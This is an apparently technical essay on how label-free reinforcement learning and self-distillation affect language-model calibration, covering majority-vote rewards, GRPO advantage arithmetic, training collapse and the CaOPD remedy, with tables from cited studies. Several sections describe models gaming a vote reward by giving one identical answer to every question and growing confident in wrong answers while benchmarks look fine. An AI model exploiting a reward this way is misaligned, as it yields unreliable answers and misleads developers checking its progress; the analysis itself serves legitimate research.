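Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model always gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A is right on 60% of the questions and B on the rest, so a single rollout is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence in A is 60% and A is right 60% of the time. Training on the majority votes until the model always answers A raises its accuracy to 60% but its confidence to 100%, which gives an ECE of 0.40.

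If $p$ is the probability of answering A, accuracy per rollout is $0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p$, and the ECE is $p-0.6$ when $p$ exceeds 0.6. Above that threshold, each extra percentage point of agreement on A raises accuracy by 0.2 points and ECE by 1 point.

| Probability of answering A | Accuracy per rollout | Accuracy of the majority answer | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 52% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 55% | 60% | 0.15 |
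| 0.875 | 57.5% | 60% | 0.275 |
| 1.00 | 60% | 60% | 0.40 |

The third column is constant. The model has learned nothing about which answer is right, and the whole gain of eight points comes from giving its old majority answer every time. A majority vote over the untrained model's rollouts would have had the same 60% accuracy, and its vote share would still have indicated how likely the answer was to be right.

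More generally, let $q$ be the fraction of questions on which the majority answer is right. Each one-point increase in agreement changes accuracy by $2q-1$ points and raises confidence by one point, so confidence rises faster than accuracy unless the majority is always right. Training on majority votes still improves calibration at first if the model starts out underconfident. For example, if a model gives its majority answer 60% of the time and that answer is right 80% of the time, calibration improves until the model gives that answer 80% of the time. After that, the ECE rises towards $1-q$, or 0.20. If $q$ is below one half, more agreement also lowers accuracy.

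Chen and Li's physics results for TTRL are close to this pattern. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points while the estimated vote share rose by about 5.5, or roughly 0.6 points of accuracy per point of agreement. The two-answer formula gives 0.6 for a majority that is right 80% of the time, and the untrained model's accuracy on physics was 80.2%. This is a rough check on one test set, but more agreement alone could account for a gain of that size.

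### Why dissent costs more as consensus grows

If a fraction $f$ of the rollouts in a GRPO group agree with the winning answer, the mean reward is $f$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which gives the advantages

$$A_{\text{agree}}=\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}},\qquad A_{\text{dissent}}=-\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}.$$

For a group of eight rollouts:

| Vote share $f$ | Each agreeing rollout | Each dissenting rollout | Sum over the agreeing rollouts |
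|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 0 | none left | 0 |

The advantages in a group sum to zero. As consensus grows, fewer dissenting rollouts must balance more agreeing ones, so each dissenter takes a larger penalty. A lone dissenter in a group of $G$ gets $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −5.57 with 32 rollouts. It gets the same penalty even if it is the only correct rollout. In a group of eight, a correct label would give that rollout +2.65 instead of −2.65, and the seven wrong ones −0.38 each.

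The last column moves in the opposite direction. The total push on the question shrinks as the votes converge and disappears when they are unanimous. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) Even a model that gives one answer 95% of the time produces eight matching rollouts in two groups out of three, and those groups provide no training signal. Training therefore stops correcting the answer to a question when the model is most confident about it, and a wrong answer that has become unanimous stays unless updates from other questions change it.

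He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where the loop ends. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let $p$ be the current probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the weight of a penalty for drifting away from the current model. If one round of training ran all the way to its optimum, the new probability would be

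$$p^{*}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 2, a model that starts at 60% goes to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96% in four rounds. They prove that $p$ converges to 1 and that the remaining disagreement eventually shrinks by a constant factor each round. In the limit, the model produces only solutions that end in the majority answer, in their original proportions.

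The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability. Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum, so the probability rises more slowly, and if the increases keep shrinking, it could level off below 1. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of training better than its speed. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate proof that under a vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer ends at 1, whether or not that answer is right.

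Penalizing drift from the starting model, rather than from the current one, would in principle stop the climb. By the same formula, a model that starts at 60% would end at 80% with $\beta=1$ but above 99.99% with $\beta=0.1$, and the values used in practice are often far smaller than 0.1.

### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

A pseudo-label can be wrong because the model favours a wrong answer, or because an answer the model usually doesn't give happened to win the vote in a handful of rollouts. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* calls the first error population-majority bias and the second finite-rollout variation.

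The 60/40 model shows both. With eight rollouts and ties broken at random, B wins the vote 29% of the time even though the model prefers A. With 64 rollouts, B wins about 5% of the time. More rollouts clearly help with bad luck. In the two-answer case, if the model gives the right answer with probability $\rho$, the chance that $m$ rollouts miss its true favourite is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-2m\,(\rho-\tfrac12)^2\big),$$

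which shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. (The bound is loose. For the 60/40 model and 64 rollouts it allows 28%.)

But on 40% of the questions the model's most probable answer is wrong, and the pseudo-label is correct only if the right answer wins the vote by chance. Over all the questions, 46% of the pseudo-labels are wrong with eight rollouts and 41% with 64. Adding more rollouts cannot bring the error rate below 40%.

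Identifying the questions where the majority is wrong requires evidence other than the model's own votes, because a decisive wrong majority looks exactly like a decisive right one. For example, *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the winning answer only if a proof checker confirms it. The analysis of the two errors assumes two possible answers and a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse rollouts, not GRPO. But the distinction between the errors concerns the vote, not the update, so it also applies to TTRL.

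Using more rollouts doesn't reduce overconfidence and may increase it. With eight rollouts, nearly three updates in ten push the 60/40 model towards B and undo some of the sharpening. With 64, almost every update pushes it towards A. He and colleagues found that raising the number of rollouts to 32 caused collapse in fewer steps, which is consistent with this. On closely divided questions, chance can also create bias. If the less likely answer happens to win a vote, training raises its probability, and it may then win later votes because it has become the more likely answer.

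### What longer training does

In the 60/40 example accuracy rises to 60% and stays there. Real runs with vote rewards can rise and then fall a long way.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others. Each step used 16 questions and 32 rollouts per question. They measured average accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems. When they trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset or 919 from past AIME competitions, training on votes roughly matched the best accuracy reached with correct labels. When they trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with labels, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the labelled run kept improving. At its peak, the vote-trained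 model reached about 75% of the labelled run's final performance. Accuracy also fell when training on MATH continued beyond two passes through the data.

The majority-vote reward jumped just as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Always giving the same answer maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree. Zhang, Yao and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem.

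The theorem doesn't predict this. Under the theorem, the model settles on its original majority answers, which are usually more accurate than single rollouts. One answer for every question can't have been the original majority on most of them, so the assumption of a stable majority must have failed. The timing also supports this conclusion. One pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps at 16 questions per step, so accuracy peaked when the model had seen about half of the questions, each of them once. The model was therefore learning a behavior that carried over to new questions, since it hadn't yet trained on any question twice.

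Sharpening therefore worsens calibration while accuracy holds steady or improves, whereas collapse onto a single answer for every question worsens both. When a model's votes are unanimous, its vote-share ECE equals its error rate, so its ECE approaches 1 as accuracy approaches zero. That state can fairly be called "calibration collapse". In Chen and Li's short TTRL runs, by contrast, ECE rose by less than 0.01.

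Shafayat and colleagues also took all the pseudo-labels from the model before training began, so that training could not change them. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that reached with updated votes. This supports the idea that the feedback loop between labels and training causes the collapse. Fixed labels don't prevent overconfidence, though, because the model still gets the most reward by giving the frozen majority answer every time.

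To test whether better settings would prevent the fall, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five label-free rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size of each update, the drift penalty and the number of rollouts. The model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Training with majority votes or self-certainty, the reward in Intuitor, took the longest to collapse. Rewarding the total probability of a rollout led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text.

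Whether and how soon a model collapses depends heavily on the starting model. Collapse here means that fewer than 1% of the model's rewards match what correct labels would give. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. In a separate comparison under ordinary settings, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no correct rewards by step 200, while a model of the same size already fine-tuned on reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Chen and Li's short runs on a reasoning model therefore provide little evidence of what a weaker model would do over a longer run.

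The number of training questions also matters. In runs of 600 steps each, He and colleagues saw no collapse on sets of 32 or 128 questions, but saw it every time on sets of 512 or more. On the 32-question set, the model's votes soon became almost unanimous and its accuracy held. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, which is consistent with their finding that the model drifted about twice as far from its starting point with 512 questions as with 32. Shafayat and colleagues saw similar stability on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and attribute it to the training signal vanishing once the votes are unanimous.

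That brake comes too late for calibration, because it engages only when confidence has reached its maximum. He and colleagues showed this by training a model on 32 questions for which almost every initial majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, all the pseudo-labels were wrong and the rollouts were converging on them, yet accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would think the run had succeeded and miss that the model was approaching complete confidence in wrong answers to all 32 training questions.

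Rewards based on certainty can produce the same rise and fall without any vote. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy rewards on 7,500 MATH problems and left majority voting for later work. With self-certainty, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on 500 test problems rose from 52.4% to 58.3% after 20 steps, then fell to 45.4% after 80.

Even the early rise came mostly from the model getting better at putting its answer where the grader checked for it. In the first 20 steps, right answers in the required format increased from 260 to 288, while right answers in any format went from 291 to 289. By step 40, right answers in any format had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but its table appears to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.) However, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics improved from 53.2% to 67.0%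 over the same 80 steps.

*No Free Lunch* attributes the later decline to overconfidence, by which it means shallow reasoning, and tracks this by counting words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps". In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 under the self-certainty reward. One late rollout, from a run with an entropy reward, adds up five coefficients, gets −5 instead of −13, and answers without checking. A model that stops questioning its reasoning will plausibly also produce rollouts that agree more often, but word counts don't measure how far confidence exceeds accuracy.

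### Why wrong votes can still raise accuracy

Majority votes work surprisingly well before performance falls, given how often they are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that their effect should be judged across a batch of questions, not one question at a time. Training adds up the gradients from all the questions in a batch (a gradient is the change in the weights that most improves the reward) and makes one change to the weights they share.

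Majority votes and correct labels give different updates only on questions where the majority is wrong. If the errors on those questions point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of their number. The useful signal has a direction that many questions share, so it grows in proportion to the batch size. In a large enough batch, the signal is then larger than the summed errors, however many labels are wrong.

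To test this, they compared the two updates on the same rollouts for five Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the cosine between the updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After correction for the noise from sampling a limited number of questions, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for every model. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The update from votes still raised the expected chance of a right answer on 82% of them, because the effect of the other questions in the batch outweighed that of their own wrong labels.

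The effect of wrong rewards depends on whether the errors have something in common. Wilson and colleagues took correct labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped about 20% of the rewards. The cosine with the correct direction stayed at 1 within error when they chose the flips at random, but dropped to 0.29 when they applied the same rule to every question, based on rollout length. When the length rule flipped 31% of the rewards, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have moved slightly away from the correct direction.

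This also suggests why collapse is so destructive. When a model gives the same answer to every question, its error is shared about as widely as possible, so nothing cancels it. This is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues trained for only about 20 steps and did not analyse the sharp rise in entropy that began after step 15.

They also expect votes to fail when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate, which seems to conflict with He and colleagues' stable runs on 32 questions. The conflict eases because errors did accumulate on the 32 questions with wrong majorities, until no label was right, but didn't spread to the benchmarks before the training signal ran out.

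The cancellation that protects accuracy probably does not protect calibration. Vote training makes the model increasingly overconfident on questions where the majority answer is wrong, and the two rewards differ only on those questions. An error can cancel out of the average direction of training and still leave the model too sure of its wrong answers.

The closest evidence comes from two runs of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions, one trained on majority votes and the other on correct labels. Accuracy on the training questions was indistinguishable through step 15. The average vote reward equals the average vote share. Its excess over accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the vote run but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 in the labelled run. The two models were about equally accurate, but the vote-trained model's answers agreed with one another more when it was wrong. Some excess is normal, so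 the growth is what matters. In the 60/40 example, the excess is 0.08 before training, when calibration is perfect, and 0.40 at the end.

Results on 500 held-out problems also look like sharpening. By step 20, training on votes had raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, but the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 by only 2.6 points. Training on correct labels raised them by 26.2 and 9.9 points. Votes therefore look almost as good as labels on single-answer accuracy, which most studies report, but the gap is larger on majority-answer accuracy.

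None of this is a measured rise in ECE, and this model's ECE may even have improved at first. Vote training improved single answers by 21 points more than the majority answer, so the untrained model's majority answer must have been at least 21 points more accurate than its single answers. A model whose answers are that scattered may well start out underconfident. If so, more agreement would first bring its vote share closer to its accuracy, but the reward has no term to stop agreement from rising once the two match.

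## Does self-distillation avoid the overconfidence?

The evidence so far suggests that self-distillation only partly avoids overconfidence. A self-distilled student learns from its teacher's next-token probabilities, which can express uncertainty, unlike a reward of 0 or 1. But a teacher that has just read a solution gives probabilities with little uncertainty, and the student will have to answer without the solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this makes distilled models severely overconfident. Their figures show milder overconfidence, and the amount depends a good deal on whether the test matches the training task.

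### How doubt can survive in the target

Suppose the answer to the restaurant question depends on a single token, which decides whether the tip applies to the whole bill or only to the entrees. The teacher's context varies between training steps. In three quarters of the steps, the context leads the teacher to assign 99% probability to the whole bill, and in the rest it leads the teacher to assign 99% to the entrees.

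If the reward is 1 for picking the teacher's favourite option and 0 otherwise, a student that picks the whole bill with probability $p$ earns $0.75p+0.25(1-p)=0.25+0.5p$ on average, which is highest at $p=1$. Distillation has a different optimum. With the forward KL loss, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$, the best student averages the teacher's probabilities and gives the whole bill 74.5%. This student is well calibrated if the contexts point to each option about as often as that option is right.

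The result changes if the loss puts the student first (reverse KL). Write $w_z$ for how often context $z$ occurs and $T_z(v)$ for the probability that the teacher then gives to token $v$. The best students are

$$S_{\text{forward}}(v)=\sum_z w_z\,T_z(v),\qquad S_{\text{reverse}}(v)\propto\prod_z T_z(v)^{w_z}.$$

With reverse KL, the student assigns about 91% probability to the whole bill. The teachers are the same in both cases, but the student's probabilities reflect far less of their disagreement.

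Distillation also has a natural stopping point. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show this by writing their method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), in the language of GRPO. With $f$ as the teacher context, token $v$ at position $t$ gets the advantage

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

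The advantage is positive when the teacher assigns a token a higher probability than the student does, and it shrinks to zero as the two probabilities converge.

How much self-distillation helps avoid overconfidence depends on the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that ordinary self-distillation treats the teacher's distribution at each position as the exact target to match, rather than as a hint about which direction to move the student. A teacher that is 99% confident in everything therefore trains the student to be just as confident.

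### Why a teacher with the solution is too sure

Most calibration figures for self-distillation come from methods that use labels. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), in which the teacher's context contains an expert's response to the same question, followed by a request for the teacher's own response. In SDPO, the context contains a correct rollout from the current batch, or feedback such as an error message. Neither method is annotation-free, but in both the student learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

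The teacher can have much more information than the student. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tool use, where it has to choose the right software function for a user's request. It solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% with the expert's response in view. They also found that students pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, sometimes opening with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. Students could plausibly pick up unwarranted certainty in the same way.

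Zhang and colleagues describe the problem in three propositions. Let $X$ be the question, $Z$ the teacher context, and $A$ the reasoning and answer. Let $\mu(X)$ be the student's probability of answering correctly, and $\mu_T(X,Z)$ the teacher's.

The information-gap proposition concerns what the student can predict. If the context affects whether the teacher succeeds, no rule $g$ that looks only at the question can reproduce the teacher's success rate:

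$$\min_g\,\mathbb E\big[(\mu_T(X,Z)-g(X))^2\big]=\mathbb E_X\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z)\mid X)\big]>0.$$

Suppose the teacher has a 95% chance of answering the restaurant question correctly with one context and a 35% chance with another, equally common one. The best estimate a student can make without seeing either context is 65%, which is off by 30 points each time.

The entropy proposition says that context narrows the range of things the teacher might write:

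$$H(A\mid X,Z)=H(A\mid X)-I(A;Z\mid X).$$

$H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is how much the context reduces it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that matching such a teacher forces the student to concentrate its probabilities without the information that would justify doing so.

The optimism proposition adds a direction to the error. Training uses contexts chosen because they help, such as correct solutions, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student would:

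$$\mathbb E\big[\mu_T(X,Z)-\mu(X)\big]>0.$$

This last proposition nearly restates its own assumption, since the proof assumes that the contexts help on some questions and hurt on none, then takes the average. It still matters more in practice than the other propositions. In the tool-use example, the teacher succeeds every time, so its success rate doesn't vary with the context and the information gap is zero. A student could predict the teacher's success perfectly by always writing 100%, but it would then be overconfident by 58 points.

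The other two proofs both treat the student's unaided behaviour as the average of the teacher's behaviour over all contexts, but nothing guarantees this for a language model. In the tool-use example, the average teacher is right 100% of the time and the student 42%. The step from a narrow teacher to a narrow student also relies on reverse KL. With forward KL, the best student reproduces the average teacher, including the disagreement between contexts. Zhang and colleagues list reverse KL in their settings, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked best in practice, and Hübotter and colleagues used a symmetric mixture of the two.

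Shenfeld and colleagues found some evidence against a general narrowing. They measured how often at least one of $k$ rollouts was right, for $k$ up to 128. A model that had only sharpened would beat the untrained model with one rollout but have little or no advantage with 128. SDFT kept its advantage over the whole range.

Knowing the solution also doesn't automatically make a teacher overconfident about the student's answer. When the teacher scores the confidence line, it can see the student's whole rollout. If the rollout ends in 96 and the expert solution in 108, the teacher should favour a confidence near zero, and the student would learn to report low confidence on questions it often gets wrong. However, the expert example in the SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues print ends with the line "Confidence: 1.0". A teacher that copies this line will favour 1.0 whatever the student has answered.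 Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from the prompt format, which would be much easier to fix than a gap between what the teacher and student know.

### What happened to stated confidence

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on two tasks. One was the chemistry part of SciKnowEval and the other was tool use. After each answer, the model wrote a confidence between 0 and 1. These are the results for SDFT when training and test used the same task:

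| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | None | 31.0% | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.307 |
| | SDFT | 49.1% | 0.972 | 0.486 | 0.387 |
| Qwen, tool use | None | 64.7% | 0.971 | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 0.996 | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| Olmo, science | None | 33.8% | 0.831 | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| | SDFT | 45.2% | 0.882 | 0.429 | 0.397 |
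| Olmo, tool use | None | 54.4% | 0.911 | 0.367 | 0.351 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 0.981 | 0.304 | 0.503 |

Zhang and colleagues' table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowing in all eight comparisons, four with SDFT and four with SDPO, although they write that distillation widened it. Confidence rose in every comparison, but accuracy rose more. On science questions, for example, Qwen's mean confidence rose by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 18.1, so the gap shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 points.

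A model with 97% stated confidence that is right half the time is still badly calibrated. Qwen's stated confidence on the tool-use task started at 0.971, so it could have risen by at most 0.029. SDFT seems to have improved the answers while leaving the existing overconfidence in place.

The clearest damage is to how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The last column gives the chance that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, this measure gives ties no credit, so a model that always writes 1.0 scores zero. For Qwen on tool use, the score fell from 0.396 to 0.085. If every remaining pair were a tie, the AUROC after training would be 0.54, so that is the most it can be, and the confidence figures are nearly useless for ranking. The same calculation puts the untrained model's AUROC between 0.40 and 0.70, so it isn't clear how useful the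 figures were before training.

This result also comes from a small test set. All the tool-use accuracies in the SDFT comparison are multiples of 1/68, which suggests that the test set had 68 questions and that the distilled Qwen model got 22 wrong. Its ranking score of 0.085 is about what would result if two of those 22 answers had lower confidence than nearly all the right answers and the rest were tied for the highest confidence. Ranking also fell for Olmo on science but improved in the other two settings.

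Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO and correct labels on the same tasks, so comparing SDPO with GRPO offers a test of the soft-target argument. SDPO had the lower ECE in three of the four settings, but in two of those the difference was about 0.01 or less. For Olmo on tool use, SDPO had the higher ECE, 0.314 against 0.286. SDPO's strict ranking was lower than GRPO's in three of the four settings. If soft targets preserve useful doubt, the benefit is hard to see in these stated confidences. Zhang and colleagues did not measure agreement between rollouts, which would show narrower reasoning most directly.

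### Training on the student's own success rate

The proposed remedy, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), keeps the teacher's guidance on the reasoning but changes the confidence the student learns to state. For each question, the student produces eight rollouts without the teacher context, and a checker marks them. If five of the eight are right on the restaurant question, CaOPD writes 0.625 into the confidence line of the student's text and into the example that the teacher sees. Distillation then proceeds as usual.

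This target is the same for every answer to a question, so the student learns to write 0.625 whether it answers 108 or 96. Over many rollouts that is perfectly calibrated, since 62.5% of them are right, but it doesn't help tell the right answer from the wrong one on the same question.

Adding CaOPD to SDFT reduced ECE in all four settings, to between 0.176 and 0.266, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Strict ranking rose to between 0.555 and 0.599. Adding CaOPD to SDPO also reduced ECE in all four settings. Some miscalibration remained. With CaOPD added to SDFT, Qwen's mean confidence on science fell to 0.382, below its accuracy of 50.0%. With CaOPD added to SDPO, Olmo was still 22.7 points overconfident on science.

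Eight rollouts per question were enough to avoid overconfidence. With four or fewer, the model stayed overconfident, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to coarse targets. With a single rollout, for example, the target can only be 0 or 1, so the model never trains on an intermediate value.

They also trained on one task and tested on the other. Here the comparison with the untrained model is essential:

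| Trained on, tested on | Model | ECE, untrained | ECE, SDFT | ECE, CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, science | Qwen | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.358 |
| Tool use, science | Olmo | 0.492 | 0.574 | 0.371 |
| Science, tool use | Qwen | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.307 |
| Science, tool use | Olmo | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.320 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the 0.599 in the first row as a complete calibration collapse, but the untrained model already had 0.587, and SDFT slightly improved its strict ranking, from 0.307 to 0.353. The description looks more accurate when the 0.599 is compared with the 0.486 of a model trained on science. Olmo's rise of 0.082 on the same test is more serious.

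SDFT lowered ECE in all four settings where the training and test tasks matched, and raised it in all four where they didn't. A likely reason is that the confident manner carries over to a new task more readily than the skill does. After Olmo was trained on tool use, for example, its confidence on science questions rose by 7 points while its accuracy fell by 1.

CaOPD transferred well from tool use to science but poorly in the opposite direction. After training on science, Qwen's stated confidence on tool-use questions was still 95.4%, while its accuracy was 64.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general skill of converting its internal uncertainty into a confidence score, but only the transfer from tool use to science fits that explanation.

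In this form, CaOPD needs labels to grade the rollouts. An appendix describes a version for tasks with no checker that counts a rollout as successful if it agrees with an answer from the teacher. For Qwen, this gave an ECE of 0.271 on science and 0.240 on tool use, nearly as good as with the checker. Zhang and colleagues call this target unsupervised, although the teacher is given the expert's response before it answers. The obvious substitute when there is no expert response is agreement with the majority. They reject this because eight identical wrong answers would get a target of 1.0.

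Self-distillation without labels can also train a model's confidence directly. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) applied this to four small models in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* and cut ECE by 56% to 78%. Whether imitating a teacher makes the student overconfident therefore depends on what the student has to match.

### When the model writes its own teacher context

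Li and colleagues removed all outside information. Their method, U-OPSD (unsupervised on-policy self-distillation), shows the teacher a majority solution and corrects only the rollouts that disagreed with it. The student writes eight rollouts per question, each up to 4,096 tokens long. An answer needs half of the votes, which is harder to reach when some rollouts are unfinished, because those count in the total but support no answer.

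The teacher keeps the original model's weights throughout, while the votes come from the student as it changes. The loss is forward KL, with a cap on how much any one vocabulary entry can contribute. Training ran for 150 steps on problems from a set of 30,000, without their solutions. These are average scores, in per cent, on five sets of competition and other mathematics problems, with Qwen3's long reasoning mode off and on:

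| | 4B, off | 8B, off | 4B, on | 8B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.0 | 43.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| TTRL | 41.8 | 43.5 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Intuitor | 42.0 | 43.5 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| OPSD, with reference solutions | 46.3 | 52.0 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| U-OPSD | 49.5 | 54.3 | 77.1 | 78.0 |

With long reasoning off, U-OPSD gained 8.5 and 10.7 points and beat the version that reads the true solutions. With long reasoning on, it gained about 2 points. The smaller differences may be unreliable because Li and colleagues report the best of several checkpoints on these same benchmarks and did not repeat the training runs. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that each AIME competition set has only 30 questions and that two random seeds can produce scores 15 points apart. Li and colleagues averaged 12 samples per question, which reduces that noise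 but doesn't make up for the small number of questions.

The teacher needs the full reasoning. When Li and colleagues gave the teacher only the majority answer, the 8-billion-parameter model scored lower after training than before. The gain therefore seems to come from having a worked solution that the teacher can compare with the student's steps. A vote reward discards that solution and uses only the final answer.

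Of 64 training questions checked, about 94% passed the vote threshold, and 86.7% of the resulting pseudo-labels were correct. With only about 60 labels, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 93%. When a pseudo-label is wrong, any correct rollouts differ from it, so training pushes them towards the wrong answer.

Reverse KL, the loss the entropy argument relies on, failed here. The average output grew from 2,700 characters at step 25 to 99,000 from step 125 onwards, and the share of rollouts with a readable final answer fell from 99% to 33%. The model was repeating phrases or brackets until it reached the length limit. Chen and Li also used reverse KL in their label-free method, N-OPSD, and its accuracy held up, so this result doesn't show that reverse KL fails in general.

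Li and colleagues report no measure of calibration, so we can only infer whether U-OPSD makes a model overconfident. The three propositions are a useful place to start.

The entropy proposition still holds, because it doesn't depend on correctness. A wrong solution narrows down what the teacher will write next just as well as a right one. Forward KL softens the effect, but probably doesn't remove it. Take the model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, and suppose that its teacher always follows the solution it reads. With eight rollouts, A wins the majority vote 71% of the time, so the average teacher gives A 71%, which is much milder than a reward that pushes straight to 100%. But once the student has caught up, A wins 89% of the time, and in the round after that more than 99%. The soft target still drifts towards certainty because the updated student supplies the next vote. Training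 then skips the unanimous questions, including those where the unanimous answer is wrong.

The information gap remains, but it is weaker. The model could have written everything in the majority solution itself, but the teacher's success still depends on which solution won the vote, and the student doesn't have that information. The gap shrinks as the vote becomes more decisive.

The optimism proposition fails as written because it assumes that the context never hurts, and a wrong majority solution does. In the 60/40 example, where A is right on 60% of the questions, the teacher succeeds 71% of the time when A is right and 29% when B is right. Its average is 54%, only 2 points above the student's 52%, yet it is certain of its answer every time. The teacher is therefore already overconfident when given a majority solution, whereas its certainty is justified when given an expert solution and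 becomes a problem only when the student copies it.

All of this concerns the vote share. U-OPSD's training text contains no confidence line such as "Confidence: 1.0" for the model to copy, so training could raise or lower the percentage that the model would write after an answer.

Chen and Li's N-OPSD should carry less of this risk, because its teacher receives solved examples of other questions and never a proposed answer to the current one. Such examples can convey format and reasoning style, but they give the teacher much less basis for confidence in one particular answer. N-OPSD's average ECE barely changed, which fits this explanation. Its physics results fit less well, because agreement among rollouts there rose to about the same level as under TTRL.

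## Would correct labels prevent the overconfidence?

Correct labels would prevent only part of the overconfidence. Training would no longer reward wrong answers for being common. But if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is still highest when the model puts all its probability on its best guess, so reinforcement learning can leave a model overconfident even if every label is right. Supervised fine-tuning on the same labels has produced much better calibration.

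The 60/40 model shows the difference, provided it can't tell the questions where A is right from those where B is. A correctness reward is highest when the model always answers A, so reinforcement learning with correct labels ends where training on majority votes did, with an ECE of 0.40. Fine-tuning on the correct answers minimizes a different quantity, the average negative log-probability of the label. If the model answers A with probability $p$, this is

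$$-0.6\log p-0.4\log(1-p).$$

This loss is lowest at $p=0.6$, where the model is perfectly calibrated. Minimizing it is maximum-likelihood estimation, which trains the model to reproduce the frequencies in its training data. When the data are correct answers, those frequencies are the right confidence levels. A model that learned to tell the questions apart could be both certain and right under either method.

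### The same labels, different objectives

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the objectives directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps on the same data from seven tasks, using fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO (direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers). On multiple-choice and classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. On mathematics and trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These are averages over the seven tasks:

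| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

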